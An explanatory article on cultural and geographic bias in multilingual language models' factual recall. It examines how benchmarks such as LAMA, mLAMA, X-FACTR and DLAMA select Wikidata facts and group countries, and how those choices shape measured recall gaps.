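# Cultural and geographic bias in the factual recall of multilingual language models

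## What factual recall is, and why the usual tests lean toward Western facts

In factual recall, a language model gives a correct fact from what it learned in training, without looking anything up. Models do this better for some parts of the world than for others, and the difference can show even in basic geography. In *DLAMA*, Keleg and Magdy (2023) tested BERT-base, an English model from 2018, on sentences of the same form, such as "The capital of France is ___" and "The capital of Egypt is ___". It named the right capital for 84.2% of the Western countries in their test and 36.4% of the Arab ones. A recall gap is the difference between a model's accuracy on facts about one set of countries and its accuracy on facts about another, and here it is almost 48 percentage points.

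Later models recalled Arab capitals about as well as Western ones. In a small pilot by Keleg and Magdy, the chatbot model GPT-3.5-turbo got 94.7% of the Western capitals and 95.5% of the Arab ones when asked in English. On twin cities, which are more obscure, it was right for 33.1% of the Western cities and 3.0% of the Arab ones, though the Arab figure rests on only 67 cities. The size of a recall gap therefore depends a good deal on which facts are tested. For years the standard collections of facts leaned toward the West. A model that has learned mostly Western facts will do well on them, and its score will look like evidence of general knowledge.

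### How a stored fact becomes a test question

Most of the older tests start from Wikidata, the free, volunteer-edited knowledge base linked to Wikipedia. Wikidata stores facts as triples, each with a subject, a relation (which researchers call the predicate) and an object, such as (Egypt, capital, Cairo). Every entity and predicate has an identifier. Andorra is Q228, "official language" is P37 and the Catalan language is Q7026, so the fact that Andorra's official language is Catalan is stored as (Q228, P37, Q7026). Wikidata lists names in many languages for each identifier, which makes it useful for multilingual tests.

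To turn triples into prompts, researchers write one template for each predicate. For place of birth, it might be "[X] was born in [Y]". Replacing [X] with the subject and [Y] with a blank gives "Dante was born in ___", and the answer is the object of the triple, Florence. The same template works for every birthplace in the collection. To ask the same question in Arabic or Korean, researchers translate the template and fill it with Wikidata's names in that language. They can therefore choose the prompt language separately from the country they ask about, for example by asking about Egypt in English or about France in Arabic.

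Fill-in-the-blank tests suit BERT-type models because these models are trained to predict words hidden (or "masked") at random in a text, using the words on both sides. For each blank, the model assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary, and the most likely word counts as its answer. The original BERT was trained on English Wikipedia and a collection of books. Its multilingual version, mBERT, was trained on the 104 largest language editions of Wikipedia.

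Today's generative models, the kind behind chatbots, learn to predict the next word from the words before it, so they can write answers of any length. Researchers can have them continue an unfinished sentence or ask them a question. Keleg and Magdy rewrote the capital template as a question for GPT-3.5 and told the model to reply with only the name of the city.

### LAMA, mLAMA and X-FACTR

The fill-the-gap method became standard with LAMA, a test that Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues introduced in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (2019) to find out whether a language model could serve as a knowledge base. They defined knowing a fact as filling the gap correctly. The largest part of LAMA has 34,039 facts from 41 Wikidata predicates, with at most 1,000 facts for each. The score was precision at first rank (P@1), the share of facts for which the model's top answer is accepted. BERT-large,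 the larger of the two BERT models they tested, scored 32.3%. It scored 74.5% on predicates where each subject has one object and each object one subject, as with capitals, but 24.3% where a subject can have several objects and an object several subjects.

Every answer in LAMA is a single token, a unit of text that a model handles as one piece. Common words are often single tokens, while rarer words and names break into several. "France" is one token, so it can be an answer, but "United States" cannot. Petroni and colleagues set this limit because a model like BERT needs an extra procedure to fill a gap of several tokens, and the settings of that procedure would obscure what they wanted to measure. They also limited the answers to about 21,000 tokens shared by all the models they compared.

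In *Multilingual LAMA*, Kassner, Dufter and Schütze (2021) translated LAMA from English into 53 languages to create mLAMA. They took the names of people and places from Wikidata and Google's knowledge graph and ran the templates through Google Translate. On average, only 43% of the triples had names in a given language, so they compared each language with English on the triples that the two shared. In 32 of the 53 languages, mBERT's score was less than 60% of its English score. The prompt language also affected the answers. For "X was created in ___", mBERT's most frequent answer was Germany in German, Italy in Italian and the Netherlands in Dutch, although the facts behind the prompts were the same.

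Jiang, Anastasopoulos and colleagues (2020) built X-FACTR, which covers 23 languages and allows answers of several words. They sampled 1,000 facts for each of 46 predicates, favouring facts that appear often in text, and wrote the templates by hand with rules for gender and case. Longer answers made the test much harder. With the simplest way of filling the gaps, mBERT scored 13.57% in English, 10.21% in French and 2.50% in Chinese.

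Keleg and Magdy summarize X-FACTR's results as showing that models recall facts better in English than in the other 22 languages. That is generally true, but there are exceptions. XLM-R, another multilingual model, scored 8.52% in Vietnamese and 8.19% in English. Models also recalled some facts only in the language of the place the facts concern. When asked in English who develops the messaging service Tencent QQ, mBERT answered "QQ", but when asked in Chinese, it correctly answered Tencent. Jiang and colleagues suspected that this was because the Chinese training text mentions the company more often. Of all the facts mBERT recalled, it recalled about half in only one language.

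Keleg and Magdy list three possible reasons why English did so well overall: machine translation may have damaged the templates, the models were trained on less text in other languages, or the facts, which were picked for an English test and then translated, may suit English better than Arabic or Korean.

There is now good evidence that wording affects the results. mLAMA translates the template and the names separately, so the finished sentence is often ungrammatical. In *Measuring the Effect of Disfluency in Multilingual Knowledge Probing Benchmarks*, Semenov and Sennrich (2025) give the example of the mathematician Sofya Kovalevskaya, whose sentence in mLAMA uses the masculine form of "was born". They translated whole sentences with Google Translate and tested Llama-2, a generative model from 2023, on both versions. With whole-sentence translation, the share of correct answers rose from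 57.9% to 67.0% in Czech and from 51.2% to 58.6% in Russian, but hardly changed in Croatian. Kassner and colleagues had earlier found only small gains when native speakers corrected the German, Hindi and Japanese templates. The two findings are compatible because no single template, even a corrected one, can agree in gender with every name inserted into it.

The suitability of the facts had received much less attention, and it was this that Keleg and Magdy set out to check.

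### What T-REx keeps and what it leaves out

LAMA, mLAMA and X-FACTR all draw their Wikidata facts from *T-REx* (Elsahar, Vougiouklis and colleagues, 2018), which matched 11 million Wikidata triples with 3.09 million abstracts, the opening passages of articles, from the English Wikipedia. Elsahar, Vougiouklis and colleagues built the collection to train software that extracts facts from text, not to provide a balanced sample of world knowledge.

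The *T-REx* project page illustrates the matching with the abstract about Andorra. A program marks the names it recognises, among them "Andorra" and "Catalan", then checks whether Wikidata has a triple that joins the two. It finds (Andorra, official language, Catalan) and adds the triple to the collection together with the sentence. The sentence need not state the fact. Here, the program matches the triple to the abstract's first sentence, where "Catalan" only introduces the country's Catalan name, and the abstract doesn't mention the official language until several sentences later. Such loose matches seldom produce wrong triples, because Wikidata has already supplied the fact. Petroni and colleagues cite a measured accuracy of 97.8%.

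The procedure does affect which facts are included. A triple about an Egyptian singer is included only if the opening of an English article contains the right names and the program recognises them. If the singer has a long article in Arabic and none in English, all the facts about her are left out. In the slides that accompany their paper, Keleg and Magdy say that the missing facts may not be in English Wikipedia, or that some part of the matching program may fail to pick them up, but they do not say how much each problem contributes.

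### Counting the Western share

For their audit, Keleg and Magdy chose 26 predicates that have a person or a place as subject or object, because only such facts can be clearly tied to a country. They listed 21 countries in Europe, North America and Oceania as Western. In each collection, they classified a triple as Western if its subject or object was a citizen of one of these countries or was located in one, and as "rest of the world" otherwise.

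By this count, 57.1% of the triples in T-REx were Western, about 1.56 million out of 2.72 million. The share was 62.7% in X-FACTR and 63.6% in LAMA. Single predicates vary widely around these totals, as a selection from Keleg and Magdy's counts shows:

| Predicate | T-REx | X-FACTR | LAMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer (P108) | 91.2% | 91.0% | 96.9% |
| Country of origin (P495) | 81.7% | 83.8% | 47.4% |
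| Place of birth (P19) | 68.2% | 68.0% | 77.4% |
| Religion (P140) | 45.5% | 48.0% | 14.8% |
| Capital (P36) | 44.8% | 41.8% | 62.0% |
| Genre (P136) | 17.0% | 18.3% | 58.8% |
| All 26 predicates | 57.1% | 62.7% | 63.6% |

The counting rule raises the Western share because it counts a triple as Western if either end is Western. For example, a twin-city triple that links a French city with a Moroccan one counts as Western. A share of 57% also doesn't prove bias on its own. The listed countries have roughly a tenth of the world's people, but Wikidata may hold more facts about them, and nobody knows what the correct share would be.

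In the same paper, Keleg and Magdy drew facts about Arab and Western countries directly from Wikidata, using the same queries for both, and checked how many were in T-REx. It contained 39.85% of the Western facts and 17.92% of the Arab ones. In a similar comparison with Asian countries, it contained 44.43% of the Western facts and 22.64% of the Asian ones. Matching facts to English abstracts therefore leaves out many Western facts, but it leaves out a larger share of the Arab and Asian ones.

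LAMA and X-FACTR are more Western than the collection they come from, and Keleg and Magdy suggest that LAMA's single-token rule may be responsible for its skew. This is plausible because an English model's vocabulary keeps familiar names like "Paris" whole and splits names that are rare in English text, so a rule against split answers should favour Western ones. The figures for capitals are consistent with this, rising from 44.8% to 62.0%. But X-FACTR has no such rule and is almost as Western as LAMA.

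Most of the rise seems to come from how much each predicate counts toward the total. T-REx's predicates vary greatly in size. "Country" (P17) alone supplies more than a quarter of the triples in the audit, and only 44.0% of those are Western, which lowers the overall share. X-FACTR takes 1,000 facts from every predicate, and LAMA takes up to 1,000. Weighting T-REx's 26 predicates equally gives an average Western share of 62.7%, exactly X-FACTR's figure. The single-token rule may still have changed LAMA's shares for individual predicates a good deal, but the changes go in both directions and roughly cancel overall. One of the drops is in country of origin, where the Western share falls from 81.7% to 47.4%.

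### The religion predicate

Religion is the exception in LAMA, since only 14.8% of its triples are Western. A typical triple is (Edward I of England, religion, Christianity). mBERT usually does best in English, but it got only 1.5% of the religion facts right in English, compared with 30.1% in Korean, 35.1% in Georgian and 54.6% in Russian.

Two quirks of the data, unrelated to what mBERT had learned about people's religions, explain much of this. One is the English template, "[X] is affiliated with the [Y] religion." An English speaker would use an adjective for [Y], such as "Christian" or "Muslim", but the Wikidata labels are nearly all nouns, such as "Christianity" and "Islam". Only seven triples have a form that fits the sentence, so the scoring marked mBERT wrong when it completed the sentence in grammatical English.

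The other quirk is that a program could get a high score without any information about the people or places in the test. Islam is the answer to 53.7% of the English triples, so a program that always answered "Islam" would get that score. mBERT scored about the same in Russian, though the comparison is approximate because mLAMA's triples differ somewhat from language to language. A default guess is an answer like this one, which a model gives for a predicate or prompt language regardless of the subject.

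Keleg and Magdy found signs of such guessing after merging "Christian" with "Christianity" and doing the same for the other religions. mBERT's most frequent answer was Christianity for prompts in Armenian, Buddhism for Thai and Korean, and Hinduism for Tamil. These look like associations with the language of the question. They lower a model's score on a test where most answers are "Islam", but raise it when the favoured answer is also the common one. Keleg and Magdy concluded that the Russian and Arabic scores don't show whether mBERT's correct answers came from factual recall or lucky guesses. Distinguishing the two would require separate accuracy figures for Muslim and non-Muslim subjects. Similar reasoning led them to build their own benchmark, DLAMA-v1, from contrasting sets of countries.

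The problem extends well beyond religion. For native language (P103), the right answer in mLAMA is French for 60.14% of the triples, so a model biased toward answering "French" would score well. Petroni and colleagues found that always giving the most common answer for each predicate scores 22.0% on the T-REx facts in the original LAMA, while BERT-base scored 31.1%. BERT's score is therefore much less impressive than it would be against a baseline of zero, although BERT wasn't necessarily guessing most of the time, since it may well have been right on different facts. Names can also make answers easy to guess. Kassner and colleagues point out that someone with an Italian-sounding name was probably born in Italy, and that LAMA contains many triples as easy as that.

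### The same tilt in newer tests

LAMA's scores for BERT are dated, but its facts are still in use. Semenov and Sennrich note that researchers still test generative models on mLAMA. Other tests use new facts but have a similar slant. Schott, Furman and Bhat (2023), in *Polyglot or Not?*, assembled 303,000 facts in 20 languages and found that the errors of Meta's LLaMA, the best model they tried, were partly related to the location of the fact's subject. In *ListQA* (2026), which tests models on lists of facts, 78% of the items come from North American content.

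The best-known recall test of recent years is probably SimpleQA, which OpenAI published in 2024. People wrote its 4,326 short questions without templates. Each has a single answer meant to be indisputable, and many concern obscure facts. *KoSimpleQA* (2025), a Korean counterpart, describes the original as mainly a test of English-centric knowledge. A Chinese version and a version in nine languages also exist. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a cleaned-up edition, allows only one question per source page so that no contributor's interests weigh too heavily. This step alone cut the set to 3,095 questions.

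In *Whose Facts Count?*, Zahra, Sk and Chung (2026) reviewed all 4,326 original SimpleQA questions and found 128 about Colombia. Of these, 117 ask when a municipality was founded, and they traced all 117 to a single contributor. Another 234 questions, or 5.41% of the test, deal with the rest of the Global South, broadly the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America. A tally by country would count 362 questions on the Global South, but nearly a third of them ask when Colombian municipalities were founded.

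## Choosing a set of countries to stand for a culture

Researchers need a rule for deciding which place a question is about before they can count SimpleQA's questions about Colombia or the Global South. They need the same kind of rule to measure a recall gap, because they have to put each fact in one group or the other. Wikidata doesn't record which culture a fact belongs to. The triple (Fairuz, occupation, singer) contains nothing about Lebanon, so researchers have to use other information Wikidata has about Fairuz, such as her citizenship.

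Most researchers use a place or a language to stand for a culture. In *Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs*, Adilazuarda, Mukherjee and colleagues (2024) surveyed 90 papers and counted 37 that used a geographical region, 35 that used a language and 17 that used both.

Using a list of countries to stand for a culture is practical. Anyone can check in Wikidata whether a singer is Lebanese, and a single query can fetch thousands of facts. Another team can rerun the query with different countries, since the software that Keleg and Magdy released takes the list as a setting. But the list groups all of a country's citizens together, whatever their language or religion, and separates people on either side of a border who may share both.

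### The lists in DLAMA-v1

DLAMA-v1 has 78,259 triples in three pairs: Arab-West, Asia-West and South America-West. Each side of a pair has its own country set, the list of countries chosen to stand for a culture or region.

| Country set | Countries |
|---|---|
| Arab | The 22 members of the Arab League |
| Asian (13) | China, Indonesia, Japan, Malaysia, Mongolia, Myanmar, North Korea, the Philippines, Singapore, South Korea, Taiwan, Thailand, Vietnam |
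| South American (12) | Argentina, Bolivia, Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Ecuador, Guyana, Paraguay, Peru, Suriname, Uruguay, Venezuela |
| Western (20 named) | Andorra, Australia, Austria, Belgium, Canada, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Liechtenstein, Luxembourg, Monaco, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Portugal, San Marino, Spain, Switzerland, the United Kingdom, the United States |

Keleg and Magdy took the European countries in their Western list from EuroVoc, the European Union's multilingual thesaurus, and added the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. They also cite the United Nations' statistical classification of world regions. Their Asian list covers East and Southeast Asia but leaves out Cambodia, Laos, Brunei and Timor-Leste.

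The paper gives the number of Western countries as 21 but lists only 20, both in the text and in the appendix. For facts with one entry per country, such as capitals, only 19 Western countries appear, while the other three sets are complete. The discrepancy hardly matters for birthplaces, where each side has 1,000 triples, but it matters a little for capitals. BERT-base scored 84.2% on Western capitals, or 16 out of 19, and a twentieth country would have made that 80% or 85%.

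The omissions from DLAMA-v1's country sets matter more. The Western set lacks the Nordic countries and Greece, presumably because EuroVoc groups them under other parts of Europe. No set includes Eastern Europe, South Asia, or any of sub-Saharan Africa except a few Arab League members such as Somalia and the Comoros. South Asia and sub-Saharan Africa have roughly two-fifths of the world's people, and DLAMA-v1 can't measure how well a model recalls facts about most of the countries where a large gap seems likely. The audit of the older benchmarks used the same Western list, so it counted facts about Swedish or Greek people as "rest of the world". A broader definition of the West would have put the Western share of T-REx above 57.1%.

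Keleg and Magdy also give each country on the lists a set of Wikipedia editions in which they look for articles about it, always including English. Switzerland has four others, including Romansh, and New Zealand has Māori, but Mongolia has Chinese and not Mongolian. All 22 Arab League members have Arabic, English and French, which leaves out Kurdish and Somali, and Paraguay has Spanish but not Guaraní, one of its two official languages. The length of the longest article found partly determines which facts enter the benchmark, so a person with a long article in Mongolian and a short one in English will rank low. The lists therefore favour subjects covered in a country's larger or more international languages.

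### Two people who are hard to place

DLAMA selects facts for a set of countries by filtering triples by their subjects. A subject who is a person must be a citizen of one of the countries, and a subject that is a place must lie in one of them. The filter applies only to the subject, whereas the audit of the older benchmarks counted a triple as Western if either its subject or its object was Western.

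A singer with both Moroccan and French citizenship passes both DLAMA's Arab filter and its Western filter. None of DLAMA's published steps removes such people from either set, so her birthplace could count once as an Arab fact and once as a Western one. For the citizenship predicate, DLAMA accepts any citizenship that Wikidata lists for her, so "France" is a correct answer even in the Arab set. This is fair, since the answer is true, but a model that associates her only with France then gets credit for recalling an Arab fact, which weakens the contrast between the two sets. The size of this effect depends on how many people the sets share, which Keleg and Magdy don't report.

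Brazil is on DLAMA's South American list, but DLAMA keeps only the triples in the South America-West pair that have names in both Spanish and English. If Wikidata has a Brazilian painter's name only in Portuguese and English, DLAMA leaves her out. As a rough guide to how often this could happen, *Initial Evaluation of Potential Bias in Coverage of Humans in Wikidata* (2026) reports that 54.1% of all people in Wikidata have a name in Spanish, though the figure for Brazilians may be quite different. The Brazilians who pass this filter are probably better known abroad than those who don't. Even if the painter is included, DLAMA tests models on her only in Spanish and English, not in Portuguese, the language in which people have probably written most about her.

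The Asian set has a stricter version of the same condition, because its facts need names in Korean. A Thai or Indonesian singer is included only if someone has added her name in Korean script. The Western facts must also meet these conditions, so the three Western sets differ from one another.

Keleg and Magdy call South America a "trickier case" for another reason. Most of its countries share an official language with Spain, which is on the Western list, so the two groups of countries have more in common than those in the other pairs.

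### Other rules for assigning facts

Researchers don't agree on which countries are Western. In *Camellia*, Naous, Savit and colleagues (2025) define the West as Europe, the United States, Canada and Mexico, because nearly all the Western names they found in Asian-language text belonged to these places. They acknowledge the omission of Australia as a limitation. Their definition also omits New Zealand. DLAMA counts both among its 20 Western countries. *Camellia* includes the other 18, along with Sweden, Greece, Poland and Mexico, which DLAMA leaves out. The two benchmarks' "Western" scores therefore don't measure quite the same thing.

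*Camellia* tests how models treat names of people, dishes, drinks, places, authors and sports clubs in nine Asian languages, and it relies on people to decide which culture each name belongs to. Nine of its authors, each a native speaker of one of the languages, labelled the names as local or Western, and a second speaker of each language labelled them again. The two sets of labels agreed closely. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and has a maximum of 1, ranged from 0.78 for Japanese to 0.97 for Gujarati. Speakers can classify things that have no citizenship, such as nihari, a stew that Pakistanis regard as Pakistani. But the work took a year and produced 19,530 names, and the benchmark still partly follows national borders, since it treats speakers of Hindi, Malayalam, Marathi and Gujarati as sharing one Indian culture.

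Tests of recall use several other rules. According to *BRoverbs* (2025), WorldBench takes national statistics from the World Bank and compares error rates by region and income level. Other tests compare single countries. *TiEBe* (2025) uses notable events, XNationQA uses questions about individual nations, and *Leveraging Wikidata for Geographically Informed Sociocultural Bias Dataset Creation* (Karmim, Pino and colleagues, 2026) uses Wikipedia articles on the culture of 20 Latin American countries.

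Letting each language stand for one country is simpler. *Investigating Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024) treats a language as a proxy for its dominant culture, but acknowledges more openly than most papers that French is spoken in Senegal as well as France and that Egyptians may choose to write online in English. *INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury and colleagues, 2026) instead uses 127 language-country pairs, because countries that share a language can differ in the correct answer to a question, such as what the voting age is.

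Some rules group topics by language instead of country. WikiOriginQA assigns a topic to the language whose Wikipedia edition covered it first. *Wikipedia Cultural Diversity Dataset* (2019) links articles to a language's cultural context through a chain of Wikidata properties. A person qualifies through their native language, and a song or building can then qualify through its composer or architect. This rule groups a Brazilian painter with other Portuguese speakers, including those in Portugal, and not with Argentines. According to the dataset's documentation, some of the links in such a chain are accidental.

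These rules would put the same person in different groups, and the resulting comparisons answer different questions:

| Rule | Where a Brazilian painter would count | What a comparison can show |
|---|---|---|
| DLAMA-v1's country sets | South America, if she has a name in Spanish and English | Whether models recall less about a region than about the West |
| World Bank groups | Latin America and the Caribbean; upper-middle income | Whether recall is worse for poorer countries |
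| Single countries | Brazil | Which countries models know least about |
| One country per language | Brazil or Portugal, whichever stands for Portuguese | Whether a model knows a country best in that country's language |
| Country-language pairs | Brazil, in Portuguese | Whether countries with the same language fare differently |
| Native speakers' judgement | Wherever the annotators place her | Whether models favour names that local people see as foreign |
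| First Wikipedia edition | Whichever language covered her first | Whether recall depends on where a topic was first documented |

The way countries are grouped can change the apparent result. *ListQA* groups its items by continent, and the models tested on it did best on content from the Americas and Europe, with South America among the highest, and worst on content from Africa and Asia. But on DLAMA-v1, every BERT model Keleg and Magdy tested scored lower on South American facts than on Western ones. The models and questions also differ, so the grouping can't explain the whole contrast. Still, a continental average for Asia combines Japan with Yemen, which DLAMA-v1 separates, and one for North America combines Mexico with the United States.

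### Objections to using countries

None of the papers surveyed by Adilazuarda and colleagues tried to define culture explicitly, so its meaning in each paper depended on the dataset. If the questions were about food in Indonesia, then "culture" meant Indonesian food. Adilazuarda and colleagues think this is a sensible strategy for something so hard to define, provided that researchers say which part of culture they have measured.

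The most common complaint from other critics is that a country contains many cultures. *Culture is Not Trivia* (Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman, 2025) reviews the limitations that researchers acknowledged in 57 papers. Nationality stood for culture in 36% of the papers, and in 28% the researchers admitted that their categories were too coarse to capture differences within a group. *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens* (AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) identifies the same problem in six of the benchmarks it examines, including one that puts Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand under a single label. Another of the six is X-FACTR, an odd choice because it organises its prompts by language and doesn't divide its facts into national groups. The criticism fits DLAMA-v1 better, because that dataset counts a Kurdish novelist with Iraqi citizenship as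 Arab and a Quechua-speaking musician from Peru simply as South American.

Cultures also extend across borders. The singer with Moroccan and French citizenship is an ordinary example. AlKhamissi and colleagues draw on anthropologists who regard nation states as political constructions, shaped by colonisation and migration, whose borders never separated distinct cultures. They would still keep the nation as "one layer among many", alongside local, diasporic and transnational ties.

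Both objections have more force against tests of values and customs than against tests of recall. A benchmark with questions about what people do "in Chinese culture" may mark a model wrong for an answer that is true of millions of Chinese people. A person's birthplace doesn't vary in this way. If DLAMA-v1 puts the Kurdish novelist in the Arab set, his birthplace is still a fact that a model either recalls or doesn't. But the average score becomes harder to interpret, because it may combine groups the model recalls many facts about with groups it recalls few about, and a few countries may dominate it. Japan, for instance, is among the correct answers for most of the 1,000 Asian triples on the country of origin of things like films and other works, so the "Asian" score on that predicate largely measures recall of facts about Japan.

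Another objection is that the facts themselves may capture little of a culture. *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing* (2026) points out that a benchmark can look cross-cultural while testing "only one thin slice of culture", such as trivia. Anthropologists distinguish a thin description, which records what an outsider sees people do, from a thick one, which includes what it means to them. A DLAMA triple holds even less than a thin description, since it can record that a musician plays the oud, but not when people play it or why a particular song matters to them. Most of the benchmark's 20 predicates, such as record label, capital and place of death, would apply equally well anywhere. Keleg and Magdy took them from mLAMA to compare results, and they acknowledge that this may have excluded relations that matter more in some cultures.

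Convenience largely determines which countries researchers use to stand for a culture. *CultureMINE* (Chakraborty, Caplan and colleagues, 2026) examined 320 papers that introduced datasets on culture and found that researchers based these datasets less often on values surveys or social science theories than on other sources. It describes a trade-off between working at scale and representing culture precisely.

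### How far the proxy argument goes

Keleg and Magdy anticipated much of this. In their ethics statement, they say that the country lists are "just a proxy for acquiring a more diverse set of facts" and that terms such as "Arab cultures" simplify the differences between countries. They seem to mean that they still consider Asian cultures closer to one another than to Western ones, although the printed sentence reverses the comparison.

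This is a convincing defence of how they collected facts. T-REx covers South American facts thinly, as it does Arab and Asian ones. It contained 17.68% of the South American facts in DLAMA-v1, compared with 32.22% of the Western facts in the same pair. Querying Wikidata by country adds the missing facts, whether or not Arab League membership is a good definition of Arab culture. Adilazuarda and colleagues reach a similar view of contrasting a region with the West. They call the practice "sociologically problematic", because the West has as many different cultural groups as anywhere else, but practically useful for showing that models represent non-Western practices poorly.

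Using a set of countries to stand for a culture is harder to defend when interpreting the scores. Keleg and Magdy describe DLAMA-v1 as "culturally diverse" and conclude that the Arabic and Korean models do better on "culturally proximate" facts. They compared facts about the citizens and places of the listed countries, provided that Wikidata had the right names for them. A low score on the Arab set is good evidence that a model recalls less about people and places in Arab League countries, but poor evidence of how well it understands Arab cultures, and it gives no information about Kurdish or Amazigh culture within those countries. Splitting the scores by country would help, and Wikidata already has the data to do this.

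Zhou and colleagues suggest a more modest aim for much of this research, which they call localisation. Researchers would decide what a system is for and who will use it, then test whether it works for those people. They point out that for a health chatbot, how much users know about medicine may matter more than their nationality. For a general reference tool used in Egypt, it makes obvious sense to test facts about Egypt, and a list of countries is a reasonable way to find them.

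### Customs instead of facts

An earlier benchmark, *GeoMLAMA* (Yin, Bansal and colleagues, 2022), also compares countries, but it tests whether models have learned everyday customs that vary from place to place. It pairs the United States with English, China with Chinese, India with Hindi, Iran with Persian and Kenya with Swahili. People from the five countries proposed 16 topics, such as staple foods and the colour of wedding dresses, which the team turned into 3,125 prompts. The same sentence works for every country. For example, "In traditional American weddings, the color of wedding dress is usually ___" should give white, and replacing "American" with "Chinese" should give red. Yin and colleagues left out facts specific to one country, such as the names of presidents and festivals, because these often involve words that are rare in the other languages. DLAMA-v1, by contrast, consists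 largely of such names.

The models chose from a list of possible answers, and the scoring adjusted for how common each answer is in general. Each answer's score was *s* = *l* − *l′*, where *l* is the average log-probability of the answer's tokens in the sentence that names the country, and *l′* is the same average for the sentence without the country. If a model gives "white" a high probability for weddings in general, the subtraction removes that advantage and leaves the effect of adding "Chinese".

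Yin and colleagues tested 11 multilingual models. Nearly all scored between 30% and 40% on each country, which was 2 to 15 points better than random guessing. The researchers found no built-in advantage for the United States, and the best language for asking about a country was often not its own. A possible reason is that people seldom write down what everyone around them already knows, so an American has little reason to mention that a wedding dress was white. These are old models, and their scores on customs can't be compared directly with scores on facts. GeoMLAMA also relies on countries as much as DLAMA-v1 does. It accepts the answers that most respondents supported in a survey, which had 33 replies across all five countries, or fewer than seven per country on average. That is a very small sample for wedding customs in India, which has more than a billion people.

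## Drawing comparable facts from Wikidata

After choosing the countries, researchers need to collect facts about each set in the same way. Otherwise, a recall gap might come from the collection method rather than the model. Keleg and Magdy do this in five steps, which they illustrate with country of citizenship (P27), a predicate that links a person to a country.

### Finding and ranking the subjects

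The first step is a query to Wikidata. The researcher gives DLAMA's software a predicate, a list of countries and the types of subject and object, here a person and a country. The software turns these into a query in SPARQL, the language that programs use to search Wikidata. A simplified version for two Arab countries looks like this:

```
SELECT ?person ?country WHERE {
  VALUES ?country { wd:Q79 wd:Q822 }
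  ?person wdt:P31 wd:Q5 .
  ?person wdt:P27 ?country .
}
```

Q79 is Egypt, Q822 is Lebanon, and the line with P31 and Q5 limits the results to humans. Replacing the two Arab countries with France and Germany gives the Western version. For a predicate such as place of birth, the query keeps the citizenship filter and adds a line to retrieve the birthplace. The software also fetches links to each subject's Wikipedia articles.

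The second step ranks the subjects by the length of their longest Wikipedia article. In Keleg and Magdy's slides, the unsorted American results include the wrestler Bret Hart (201,353 bytes), the actor Harrison Ford (81,422) and the composer Matthias Pintscher (6,923). After sorting, Donald Trump comes first with 417,652 bytes and the American football player Tom Brady second with 408,608.

Many facts in Wikidata have no reference, and Keleg and Magdy use the length of a subject's Wikipedia article as a rough sign that a fact is reliable. They reason that people who write a long article think its subject is important and will want the facts to be right. They preferred length to page views because subjects from groups that Wikipedia covers thinly can still rank high by length. Their software can also rank subjects by the number of edits to their articles.

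Each measure favours different people. *Pantheon 1.0, a manually verified dataset of globally famous biographies* (2015) uses the number of Wikipedia language editions that have an article on a person, with a threshold of 25. Brady ranks second in DLAMA but falls short of this threshold because his fame is mostly American. Edit counts depend partly on bots. *Understanding Structured Knowledge Production* (Ma and Zhang, 2023) found that bots had made about half of the recent edits to Wikidata's entries for German citizens and just over a third of those to its entries for Vietnamese citizens. DLAMA would count edits to Wikipedia articles instead, but bots edit those too.

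Length also depends on which editions the researcher includes. *A cross-verified database of notable people, 3500BC-2018AD* uses word counts from only seven editions, all in Western languages, and acknowledges that this leaves a Western bias in its measure of notability. DLAMA reduces this problem by using local editions as well as the English one.

Measuring article length in bytes makes articles in some scripts seem longer than they are. In Wikipedia's encoding, an unaccented Latin letter takes one byte, an Arabic letter two and a Thai or Burmese character three. A Thai article therefore counts as three times as long as an Indonesian one with the same number of characters. DLAMA ranks each country set separately, so this doesn't give the Asian set an advantage over the Western one, but it may push Thai subjects above Indonesian ones within the Asian set.

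### Collecting answers and names

The third step fetches every object that Wikidata lists for each subject. For the singer with Moroccan and French citizenship, the query for the Arab set returns only Morocco, and this second query adds France. Earlier benchmarks accepted one answer per fact, even where several were true, whereas DLAMA-v1 accepts, for example, both Africa and Asia as Egypt's continent.

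Accepting several answers can help with disputed facts, but only if Wikidata's editors have recorded more than one position. Keleg and Magdy warn that editors' views may bias the facts they enter, especially in areas of political or sectarian conflict. For instance, people disagree about whether to name Jerusalem or Ramallah as the capital of Palestine, a member of the Arab League. A model's score on that fact depends on what editors had entered by the time Wikidata was queried.

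The fourth step fetches the names of subjects and objects in each chosen language and discards any triple that lacks one. Trump and Brady both have names in Arabic, so they stay. Every remaining fact can be tested in both languages, so a lower score in Arabic can't be due to a different selection of facts. Most predicates still end up with exactly 1,000 triples on each side, so DLAMA must replace the discarded triples with ones from further down the ranking.

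This rule removes many subjects, especially obscure ones. *Increasing Coverage and Precision of Textual Information in Multilingual Knowledge Graphs* (2023) found that fewer than 15% of the less-viewed entities in Wikidata had a name in Japanese or Chinese. Even among the most-viewed tenth, many lacked names in German, Spanish or French. *Initial Evaluation of Potential Bias in Coverage of Humans in Wikidata* reports that 18.2% of people have a name in Hindi and 5.1% have one in Swahili. A Kenyan version of DLAMA in Swahili and English might therefore have few people to choose from, although Kenyans are presumably more likely than others to have a name in Swahili.

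Tanwar, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025), in *Do You Know About My Nation?*, object that the rule leaves out culturally important subjects, such as India's Mahatma Gandhi Marine National Park. DLAMA-v1 doesn't cover India, so the park was never a candidate, but the objection still applies to the method. For their own benchmark, XNationQA, they took lists of leaders, wars, national parks and UNESCO sites in nine countries from the English Wikipedia. They found the answers in Wikidata and filled the gaps by hand. They then translated the names and answer options from English into six languages with GPT-4, and the question templates with Google Translate. Because the names are translated, no subject is dropped for lacking one, and all 1,760 appear in all seven languages.

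To check the translations, Tanwar and colleagues translated 1,000 questions per language back into English and compared the results with the originals. The average score was 54.74 on BLEU, a measure of shared word sequences that runs from 0 to 100. Harmless rewording can lower this score, as can mistakes. Language experts also rated the questions for grammar, fluency and coherence. The average rating was 4.55 out of 5, with Russian lowest at 4.25.

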